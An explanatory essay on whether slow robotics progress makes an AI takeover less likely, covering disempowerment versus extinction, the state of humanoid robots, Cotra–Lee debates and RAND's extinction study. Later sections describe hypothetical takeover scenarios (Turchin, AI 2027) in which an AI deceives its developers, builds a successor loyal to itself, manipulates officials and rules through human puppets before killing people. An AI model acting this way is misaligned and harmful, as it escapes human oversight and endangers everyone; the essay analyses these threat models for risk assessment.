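# Whether slow progress in robotics is reassuring if AI could disempower humanity without physical force

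## The argument that AI needs robots to take over

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, whether or not anyone dies. Researchers disagree about whether it could happen, and those who think it could disagree about when. One of the older reasons for expecting it late, if ever, is that AI systems depend on human physical work. Their computers need mines, chip factories, power stations and repair crews, where people still do a great deal of the physical work, and nobody yet builds robots that could replace those people. Slow progress in robotics gives humanity time if AI systems need such robots before they can take control, but less time if they could gain control through persuasion, planning and money.

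### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

The worry is about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Suppose a company uses an AI system to raise its sales figures and the system learns to forge orders. That system is misaligned, although it does not threaten anyone's future. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses a related concept, the potentially rogue AI, which is an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. His definition depends on what a system could do, so the system that forges orders would not meet it.

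Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to steer their collective future and have no realistic way to regain it. A takeover can cause this, but it can also happen without one, if people willingly hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take any of them back. If AI systems seized control and people won it back a month later, that takeover would not count as disempowerment.

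Nobody has to die in either case. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed an example in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee granted that an AI model might one day make all the high-level decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces did exactly what it told them, though he doubted that people would put up with it. A population that did put up with it, and that had lost any way out, would be disempowered even though its members were still alive and busy.

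Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if the surviving humans have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and permanently lack realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on machines or temporary delegation is not enough. Meaningful influence is the practical ability to shape important objectives, contest decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. It does not require someone to watch over every machine. A city that lets software run its traffic lights, but keeps engineers who can replace the software, has delegated a task. A state would have lost much of this ability if nobody could replace or overrule the systems running its payments, courts and power grid. If it also had no realistic way to regain that ability, the loss would be permanent, however prosperous its citizens.

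Their notation helps to keep two questions apart. H stands for effective human agency at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Q stands for the probability that people avoid its permanent loss, given some specified hazardous AI process:

Q = P(not E | F)

where E is the permanent loss of agency and F is the hazardous process. H describes the present state and Q the prospects. An occupied country with strong allies might, by analogy, have a low H and a high Q, while a comfortable society sliding into dependence could have a high H and a falling Q. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers on either quantity and do not claim that anyone can yet calibrate them. For the robot question the distinction matters a good deal. People who still do the machines' physical work might have an H close to zero, and what their indispensability could do for them is keep Q up.

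Extinction is a much narrower outcome, in which no member of *Homo sapiens* survives. A catastrophe could kill billions without causing it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore hold predictions of extinction to a higher standard, noting that human populations live far apart and some depend little on modern infrastructure. If a process wrecked the world's institutions, something else would still have to kill the survivors.

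Physical force means killing, injuring, confining or disabling people, or credibly threatening to. It includes locking workers inside a building but not talking them into staying there. A non-physical route is a path to disempowerment in which the AI uses no physical force and relies on persuasion, money, dependence or institutions. Persuasion here means any communication, honest or deceptive, that changes what people believe or do. A non-physical route would probably also require strategic planning and economic agency. Strategic planning is choosing and revising a long course of action against others who react to it. Economic agency is the ability to earn, hold and spend money, make contracts and hire people with little human help.

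### The premises

Put in order, the argument from robots runs as follows.

1. Control over humanity requires physical work or physical force on a large scale.
2. AI systems can supply that work and force only through robots.
3. Robots capable enough, in sufficient numbers, are decades away.
4. So an AI takeover is decades away.

The fourth line follows from the first three. On this view, robots are a bottleneck, because a shortage of them limits the result however plentiful the other inputs are, including brilliant programs.

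Premise 1 combines two needs that may not arise together. AI systems need physical work to keep their hardware running, and they may need force to overcome people who resist. An AI that meant to kill everyone and survive would have to replace all the human labour it relied on. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems with enough machines to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks self-sufficiency seems to be a requirement for an AI to carry out full extinction, but this holds only for an AI that means to survive. One that planned badly, or placed no value on its own survival, might destroy people and itself together. An AI that meant only to govern could still rely on several billion human workers.

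Sienicki and Sienicki answer the objection that AI has no body by listing software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators as channels of influence alongside robotic bodies. They caution that experiments in which language models call outside software show tool use under test conditions, not that such models could reliably run critical infrastructure. Still, because premise 2 says "only", it must rule out every one of the non-robotic channels, including human operators.

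The next section examines premise 3 by looking at how close robots are to doing human physical work. Two further sections test premise 1. One covers whether the robots must exist before AI systems gain control or could come afterwards, and the other covers whether controlling people takes force of one's own. Much of premise 2's appeal comes from the idea that people who do the physical work can refuse to do it. The section on whether being needed keeps people in power examines that idea, and the sections on persuasion, strategic planning and economic agency consider how well AI systems could get people to work for them.

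### Who has argued this way

Well before the current generation of AI, bloggers commonly pointed out that machines depend on people. World of Weird Things' *ok, who unplugged the matrix?* (2008) argued that robot overlords would need humans to repair them, maintain them and supply their energy, and added that human bodies withstand strain that would cripple a machine.

Lee expanded the argument in August 2014, in an article for the news site Vox that responded in part to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises his five reasons. Two of them concern whether machines could become intelligent enough to matter. Lee argued that most of the information needed to solve hard problems is not written down. He gave the example of an English speaker locked in a room with books about Chinese, who would never become fluent without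 meeting Chinese speakers. He also doubted that anyone could emulate a human brain, because slight errors in modelling each neuron would grow as they do in a weather simulation. Both reasons are much less reassuring now, because language models write fluent Chinese after learning mostly from text, and their developers did not build them by emulating brains. The concern about unwritten knowledge remains plausible in a more practical form. In the debate with Cotra, Lee thinks it quite possible that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories would take decades.

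Lee also gave an economic reason in 2014, arguing that intelligence loses value as it becomes abundant and that the most valuable resources will be naturally limited ones such as land, energy and minerals. These resources could be a bottleneck for an AI, but a weaker one than being unable to do physical work, since an AI with money could buy them.

The most important reason here is that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Lee thought this unlikely to change because robots able to build and fix all the world's machines would be fantastically complex and would need still more robots to service them, which he called an infinite regress. The regress does not follow logically, because robots could service one another, just as a doctor who falls ill can go to another doctor. A population of machines escapes it once its members can, between them, build and repair every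 kind of machine in the population. Lee himself observed that evolution had solved the problem by starting from the self-replicating cell. Building such a population is still a hard engineering problem that would take an unknown amount of time, and premise 3 is a claim about how long.

His last reason deserves more attention than it gets. "To get power, relationships are more important than intelligence," he wrote. He argued that nobody could seize the world without thousands of helpers, and he saw no reason why a computer should recruit them any better than a human scientist could. The argument from robots depends on this claim about persuasion, because if an AI could enlist people in large numbers, they could do the physical work in place of robots and premise 2 would fail.

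Lee returned to the subject in his newsletter, Understanding AI, where he wrote that intelligence helps anyone who wants to take over the world, but control also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of these. One reader objected that a person can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities he will never visit, and pointed to an essay in which Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without bodies of their own. In a reply that is unsigned but evidently his, Lee asked what the AI would do next if it had a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers. He argued that a large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would report it. A deserted island would need ports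 and airports first. Small workshops around the world might make small arms, but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

These are strong obstacles to raising a private army, but much weaker ones for an AI that spends the trillion dollars on company shares, lobbyists and salaries. In the same discussion, another reader suggested that an AI might make it harder for certain people to vote or attend meetings. A reply apparently from the author accepted that AI could well affect politics in unpredictable ways, but called this a very different claim from literal human extinction. Another such reply called it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and recommended keeping AI out of control of weapons and other key infrastructure. The conclusion in line 4 is broader than the one Lee argued for, because it covers slow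 and bloodless takeovers as well as fast and violent ones.

He did defend the claim about recruitment in replies under another Understanding AI article, again unsigned but evidently his. He wrote that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and sit face to face with them, and that an AI starts with no friends and cannot meet anybody. He also doubted that fast thinking leads to fast action. A million AI systems thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket very quickly, he wrote, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

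Other writers have kept the physical part of the case and given up the rest. In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin withdrew her earlier doubts that machine learning could produce full intelligence, and she now expects the industry to create real minds eventually. She still holds that an AI can master the physical world only by interacting with it. *Yudkowsky's Golem*, a post on the blog Thoughts of Stone, makes a more strategic argument. It reasons that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to wait until it could survive without help, which would take a vast workforce in mining, metals, construction, power and chip manufacture. The post considers humanoid robots the more likely workforce but allows that enslaved humans might serve, which already gives up premise 2. The argument is also about when an AI would kill people, and an AI that was waiting to do so might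 long since have passed the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome even if the takeover is not yet visible.

In his debate with Cotra, Lee still bases his argument on AI's need for physical bodies. He thinks self-sufficient AI is decades away, while Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. But he concedes that the society in which AI directs people through cameras and earpieces would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything humans do at a reasonable cost. During that period, AI would still need human workers, tens of millions of them by his estimate, and people's unwillingness to take orders from it, rather than the shortage of robots, would keep them in charge.

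### What slow robotics could reassure anyone about

Calling slow robotics reassuring doesn't specify which outcome it makes less likely, by how much, or until when. The case is strong for deliberate extinction by an AI that intends to survive, because the AI would need a replacement for human labour. Even there, Cotra leaves open the possibility that very capable systems could direct laboratory work towards small self-replicating machines, without needing humanoid robots. For disempowerment, the case depends on how much of the risk comes from scenarios that require robots.

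How much slow robotics reduces the risk of disempowerment depends on how much of that risk requires robots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk over the next 20 years would be 10% without a delay in robotics, but capable robots will not arrive in that time. The delay removes only the part of the risk that requires robots. If that part is 70% of the total, a 3% risk remains. If it is 30%, a 7% risk remains.

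Even these figures rest on the assumption that an AI gives up when one route is closed, but a system that plans may take another. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but the alternative routes must be examined before claiming anything about overall risk. If a fraction k of the blocked risk moves to routes without robots, the remaining risk is r × (1 − s + s × k).

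| Share of the 10% risk that needs robots | Risk left if none of it moves | Risk left if half of it moves |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 7% | 8.5% |

No one has measured s or k. People who think control always depends on force will set s near 1 and k near 0 and find slow progress in robotics very reassuring, while those who think an AI could gain control through money or persuasion will set s near 0 and k near 1 and take little reassurance from it.

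The same caution applies to any estimate that counts only disasters. Sienicki and Sienicki split existential risk, in which they include permanent disempowerment, into a part that passes through a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that does not. They insist that the second part, which includes gradual disempowerment, can be left out only by explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. A shortage of robots may do a lot to prevent an AI from winning a war, but it may do little to prevent people from handing over decisions voluntarily.

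A delay in robotics postpones the risk that depends on robots. The seven percentage points of risk that disappear from the 20-year window in the first row of the table can return once the robots arrive, unless people have used the time to make AI systems safer or to keep them out of positions from which they could exploit the robots.

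## How close robots are to doing human physical work

Premise 3 says that robots capable enough to replace people, in sufficient numbers, are decades away. Results from the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 might cast doubt on this. Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. It also beat the human records at 400 and 1,500 metres, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). But Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks it is easier to put people on the Moon than to build a humanoid that loads and empties a dishwasher dependably.

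### Why running is easier than handling objects

Robots can learn movements like running in simulation. A program tries a movement on a virtual copy of the robot, receives a score, adjusts the movement and tries again. A computer can run a huge number of these attempts in seconds. This works well when the simulation closely matches reality, as it does for running, because engineers know the weight and joints of their own robot and "the floor doesn't do anything," as the head of one robot company told Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, in 2026.

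Objects are much less predictable. A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water all behave differently when a robot picks them up. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) gives the example of a T-shirt, which changes shape as soon as someone lifts one corner. A robot trained in a simulation that gets the cloth slightly wrong learns a movement that fails on a real shirt. Jim Fan, who directs robotics at the chip company Nvidia, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot performs a routine perfectly until it meets a kerb or a small child that the simulation did not include.

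Developers are working on richer simulations, but these do badly in situations unlike the ones they learned from. The alternative is to collect examples in the real world. Typically, a person steers the robot by remote control through a 10- to 30-second task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but robot companies have to produce most of their own examples. The Chinese manufacturer Agibot does this in a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" that includes a mock convenience store.

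### Holson's tasks

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson set robots 15 tasks that he thought would require new techniques. They included getting through self-closing doors, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Most would be trivial for an eight-year-old. The robot had to work without human control, in one uncut video, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

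Three and a half months later, the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. The robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. The company had trained its model on each task separately, with under nine hours of examples for most. The robot also peeled an orange, but it broke the rules by using a metal tool.

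A robot that fails half the time at making a sandwich is a long way from replacing a kitchen worker, though the company had not tried to get the highest success rate it could. Earlier training on other physical work had evidently helped with the new tasks, because a standard vision and language model that had the same task-specific training, but had not first learned from large amounts of robot data, completed none of them. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson had expected home robots to be 15 years away. Robots completed nearly all his tasks about 15 months sooner than he had predicted.

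Holson published a harder list in January 2026. The tasks in his *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet and helping a person carry a coffee table through a door. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them. Some robots have come close to individual tasks. Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, describes contests in hotel rooms and a flat in Beijing, and VietnamPlus' *Robot hình người tranh tài với những thử thách* reports that humanoids in China hammered nails. But people remotely controlled some of the robots in the Vietnamese report, which Holson's rules forbid, and neither report mentions a claim to one of his medals.

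### From a demonstration to a job

Even a robot that could do everything on both lists would have to cope with unfamiliar places and objects. In May 2026 a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot pick boxes off shelves in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took about 40 seconds per item, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The company had to retrain the robot for every new product, and ordinary automation has usually already taken over any single task that justifies that much effort. Robots may be improving at unfamiliar tasks. OODA Loop's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain* reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model directed robots through tasks it had never explicitly trained on, but that is the company's own account.

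Reliability is a separate problem, and it gets worse as jobs get longer. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes will finish a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. Rebuilding an engine takes many more steps than that, and the best current demonstrations last a few minutes. A business that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models told the developer in early 2026 that success rates had clearly improved, but the business still had a remote team to step in when the robots got stuck.

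Touch may be the hardest of these obstacles. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds, but after researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles with the matches and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, while a robot hand mentioned in Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* has 94 touch sensors.

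Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and language because engineers knew how to capture the right signals. Telephone engineers, for example, had already worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so he thinks companies that train robots on video of people's hands are collecting the wrong data. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that humanoids will do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades.

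One of Brooks's readers pointed out that sceptics used to argue similarly that a machine could not master language from text alone, without experiencing the things that words refer to. Physical Intelligence's results also count somewhat against Brooks. His essay used Holson's tasks to show how far robots had to go, and within months a robot with simple grippers had done most of them. He could fairly reply that the robot learned them one at a time and failed about half the time.

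His forecast is also narrower than premise 3, because it concerns humanoids that can step into any human job without changes to the workplace. He expects plenty of robots within 15 years, many with wheels instead of legs and grippers or suction cups instead of hands. An AI that needed physical work done would not particularly need humanoids, and it could redesign a factory to suit the machines it had. He also advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot in case it falls. That danger is a serious obstacle to selling robots to hospitals, but it would hinder an AI indifferent to human safety much less.

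Lastly, robots break. Wires that bend repeatedly eventually snap, and the American company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. Brooks says no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Every repair costs money, and if people have to do the repairs, the work still depends on human workers, as the argument assumes.

### Shipments, prices and use

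Manufacturers are nonetheless selling many more robots. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cites a count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives counts of 19,100 and, for Chinese manufacturers alone, over 30,000. Companies also disagree about whether robots on wheels count as humanoids, and Unitree, one of the two largest manufacturers, objects to including them. But even the lowest of these half-year counts exceeds the roughly 13,000 shipments that Fortune (2026) gives for all of 2025.

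Few of these machines do the work an economy depends on. Counterpoint found that over 60% of shipments went to entertainment, data collection or research. Manufacturing received 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, according to the firm's figures in Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026). Together, those shares come to about 3,900 robots in six months for all the world's factories and warehouses. However, the 27% of shipments that Counterpoint assigns to data and research could help supply the examples developers lack.

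Robot prices have fallen quickly. A humanoid in a New York University laboratory cost around $1 million new in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent today costs about $50,000, according to an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Unitree's average price fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan. But Jacobs's *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* quotes a McKinsey partner as saying that the machine accounts for only about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots, and the rest goes on safety systems. If those other costs stayed the same, a 72% cut in the machine's price would reduce the total by only 14%. Humanoids may reduce some of the other costs because they are lighter than industrial robots.

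Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoids to ship in all of 2026. Even if each worked as well as a person, they would fall far short of the tens of millions of workers that Lee thinks an AI would need. Forecasts of how soon that will change differ widely. The research firm Omdia thinks annual shipments could pass one million by the early 2030s, while the consultancy FEV expects only about one million humanoids to be at work worldwide by 2035.

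### Bodies or control software

How long the shortage of capable robots lasts depends partly on whether hardware or software is holding them back. Remote control is a partial test, because if a person can do a job by steering a robot, the hardware is good enough and only the software is missing. At a Tesla event in 2024, the company's Optimus robots served drinks, but apparently with people steering them, which means the hardware could do the job and Tesla lacked the software to do it without them.

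This suggests that a much better general AI could learn to control existing robots as people do. A reader of Inference Magazine argued that people get fairly good at steering an unfamiliar robot within hours, so an AI that could not do the same would hardly have undergone an intelligence explosion. In an early sign of this ability, The Economist reports that OpenAI's language model Astra, which was not designed for physical work, can control a robotic arm and teach itself to paint, presumably on a canvas or paper, the Golden Gate Bridge. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, told The Economist that once robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, existing AI will be able to link them into complex jobs. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself, though he has a commercial interest in such forecasts.

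The Economist also writes that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. About a year earlier, Brooks had written that no human-like robot hand had shown much dexterity in any general sense. They may disagree partly because they mean different things by "dexterity", since The Economist concedes that robot hands cannot match human ones for sensitivity. Strength is also a problem. Inference Magazine cites payloads of 9 kilograms for a NASA robot hand and 4 kilograms for another advanced model, while an average man can lift 20 kilograms in each hand.

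Physical Intelligence's results suggest that both hardware and software limit what robots can do. The company's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange unaided, and no software could have changed that. But it succeeded at the other tasks on some attempts and failed on others, so better control would presumably have raised its success rate. In the remote-control test, the person steering usually cannot feel what the robot touches, so when the robot fails, it may be hard to tell whether its body or the controls are at fault.

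If software is the main obstacle, premise 3 offers much less protection against advanced AI than it appears to. An AI clever enough to be dangerous might also be able to run existing robots, and the remaining delay would be the time needed to build more.

### How fast robots could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, tries to estimate that time. It describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers and perhaps raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines build things much faster than large ones can.

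One of Forethought's estimates for the second stage starts from American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half of their physical capital. If all of that output went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could shorten this to a year or less. The estimate is generous, because much of that output is goods like food and medicines, and a cereal factory cannot easily switch to making gearboxes.

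In the other estimate, a robot costs $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice a human's productivity would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would pay for itself in about five months. Forethought then allows for the cost and time of building new factories, which brings the estimate back to roughly a year. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Forethought puts it at "a few years". Robots would also get cheaper as companies made more of them, and Forethought expects their growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

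The starting assumptions matter a lot. If there were 100,000 fully capable robots and an AI needed 100 million, the number of robots would have to double about ten times.

| Time for the first doubling | If the pace never changes | If doubling time halves after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | about 5 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | about 11 years |

These periods begin only once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies and robots can do all the physical work involved. Forethought expects the pace to eventually reach a doubling every few days or weeks, but it bases that limit on the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats, which show only that nature can copy complicated things quickly. It also admits that some type of factory or machine might improve more slowly than the rest and delay the whole process.

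Inference Magazine doubts that the second stage would follow so easily. Researchers can test a new AI model entirely on a computer, but they have to test a robot physically and in real time. A simulation may suggest where to put the sensors in an artificial skin, but somebody still has to test whether the material survives a month of heavy use. Very capable AI would reduce the number of prototypes needed but not eliminate them. The shortage of data may ease sooner. One Californian robotics executive told The Economist that a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube accumulates video.

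Premise 3 is right about the present, because robots do very little of the world's physical work and nobody has demonstrated one that could take over an ordinary manual job in an unfamiliar place. Its claim that this will take decades to change is much less certain. Understanding AI predicts that the remaining problems will take "many years — maybe even decades", which could be much less than the 20 years in the earlier example. The wait could be long even with excellent AI if the main obstacles are touch and durable hands, but if the main obstacle is control, capable robots could arrive within a few years of the AI that people worry about.

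## Whether robots must come before control or can be built after it

Even if capable robots are decades away, an AI takeover might come sooner. AI systems need robots, or other machines that can do physical work, before they can survive without people, but that doesn't mean they need robots to gain control of people. Premise 1 equates the two needs. Medieval kings depended on peasants for food and still ruled them, although kings also had soldiers.

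### What an AI would need to live without people

At the start of 2026, Cotra described in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, what self-sufficient AI would have to do if every human suddenly died.

Electricity would be the most urgent problem, because the AI systems would stop running without it. Robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power supply and the data centres. For a while, the AI systems could fit more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their programs more efficient. After that they would need more chips. They would have to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build power stations and buildings for the finished chips. In the long run they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their factories and prepare for rare dangers like geomagnetic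 storms. Cotra thinks this would take new science far beyond what people know today.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that it is hard to separate the industries that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. A quartz mine, for example, needs tyres, explosives and spare parts, which also have to be made. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots, which could learn most physical jobs without a special machine for each supplier. Her forecast therefore depends on robots that can handle unfamiliar work, which is what today's robots do worst.

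If AI could run every machine in the world but people still repaired the power stations by hand, the AI systems might not survive the loss of those people. Cotra expects this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to last no more than a couple of years in the AI industry, whose companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. That is good evidence about software companies but weaker evidence about mines and power stations, where regulators have more say and equipment lasts for decades.

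In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three thresholds that a sector of the economy could cross. Adequacy is the point at which machines could still produce something, however little, if everyone in the sector stopped working. Farming has not reached it. Tractors would stand idle without people, so output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. Removing the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning each depends on the other. Parity is the point at which losing the AI systems would slow a sector more than losing the people. Supremacy is the point at which output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner now adds expense to a chess computer without improving its play.

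Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain from chip-making equipment to power stations. She thinks research is very close to adequacy and would not be shocked if it were already there. She expects parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Production would follow, once AI had spread through enough mines, factories and power stations and somebody had built enough robots for it to operate.

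In this order of events, AI systems would for a time be better at research than people but unable to keep themselves running. Self-sufficiency would arrive around the same time as production adequacy, though not necessarily at the same moment. For example, machines that made new chips more slowly than the old ones failed would meet the test for adequacy but eventually run out of working chips.

### Why extinction would have to wait

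An AI that wanted to survive would have good reason not to kill everyone until it was self-sufficient. A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND suggests that even an AI that didn't care about its own survival might have to keep running for some time, because killing the last survivors would take work.

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. Launching all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. To cause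 extinction, the AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, after most of the people who maintained its equipment had died.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the four things that the RAND team thought an AI would need. These were the objective of causing extinction, access to key cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control), the ability to operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and did not detect it. Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail.

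The climate scenario does not fit this conclusion well. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases could make Earth uninhabitable, and that these gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI tricked people into making and releasing enough of them, it might not need to be running when the last person died. The Sociable lists manufacturing, concealment and intent as the minimum requirements for this scenario, and does not mention the AI surviving alone. A shortage of robots may therefore be little protection against an AI that uses this method and does not care about outliving humanity.

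An AI that wanted only to rule would need just two of the four things on the list, access to important systems and the ability to persuade, and neither requires a robot. The RAND team did not study this outcome because they considered only complete human extinction.

### How many people AI still needs

Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI is ten years, though she thinks it might exist within five. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

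He based this partly on his experience with Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. When he saw them at a university, they worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere, although he could think of no major breakthrough they had needed. He expects humanoids to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

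Cotra expects stronger incentives and better AI. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can easily supply, so automating chip production could be very profitable. Lee suspects that most of the routine work in chip factories is already automated and that the rest depends on unwritten expertise. Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on that expertise, or that the systems might learn well enough to acquire it by trial and error. Lunch deliveries are poor evidence about how fast such an AI could learn, but they show that a machine can work well and still spread slowly. This counts against Cotra's expectation that machines will be deployed soon after they become capable.

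Cotra and Lee are closer on how many people AI systems depend on, which may matter more than the date. Cotra guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today, and Lee did not dispute it. Cotra would like someone to map every stage of AI production and track how the number shrinks.

Tens of millions of workers are roughly 1% of humanity or less, although they depend on others for food and housing. An AI that relied on that many people would need the cooperation of whole industries in many countries. Cotra warns that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover much easier.

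Lee doubts that AI would come to depend on only a few thousand workers, because the remaining jobs would be scattered. A mine in Chile needs a worker in Chile, and someone has to climb telephone poles and move through crawl spaces to connect cables. Even if a robot does 99% of a job, a person has to be nearby for the rest. Arithmetic supports him. If 30 million people do the work today, automating 99% of it would still leave 300,000, and getting down to 3,000 would mean automating 99.99%.

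An AI that meant to govern people would not have to reduce the number of human workers it relied on. Lee concedes that an AI could direct human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them. Even on a sceptic's timetable, then, control would be technically possible long before the AI could do without them.

### Control first, robots afterwards

Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Such systems could get people to build their robots later.

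*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, by Alexey Turchin, a writer on catastrophic risks, describes an AI that takes control of a country before it builds robots. Turchin leaves out extreme superintelligence and microscopic self-replicating machines because many people find them implausible. The AI gains power through social manipulation and human cooperation, perhaps as the adviser to a politician who wins an election, and rules in secret through human puppets. It then builds robots that build more robots, including humanoids to operate machinery designed for people. Finally, it attacks everyone else with diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. The AI needs robots for the attack and to survive afterwards, but not to take over the country. Turchin adds that an AI could even rule the whole world without robots by enslaving people.

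The weak point of his scenario is the construction period. Turchin thinks construction might take around a year, during which the country would be most vulnerable to foreign attack. Yet he also thinks the robot industry would have to become comparable in size to the whole world economy. An industry that doubled every year, which is close to Forethought's estimate for robots, would need almost seven years to grow from 1% of the world economy to 100%. An industry that large would be very hard to hide, even underground. Foreign governments would probably have several years to notice and respond, provided they recognised the factories as a threat.

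*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, describes how an AI might not need to hide its robots. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company keeps using an AI that its safety researchers suspect of working against them. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins officials' trust by giving excellent advice and warning that China will otherwise pull ahead. In that ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, although mass production of robots has not begun.

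In the scenario, human workers with smartphones and augmented-reality glasses follow the AI's instructions for building factories during 2028. Investors supply trillions of dollars, and the armed forces want the factories' weapons. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month, about 270 times the rate of humanoid shipments that Counterpoint Research reported for the first half of 2026. The AI's successor kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in mid-2030, two and a half years after people's last good chance to stop it.

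Anyone can see these robots, but the people who could stop production want more of them. Such a buildup could also happen without an AI planning it. RAND has warned that millions of robots in general use could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

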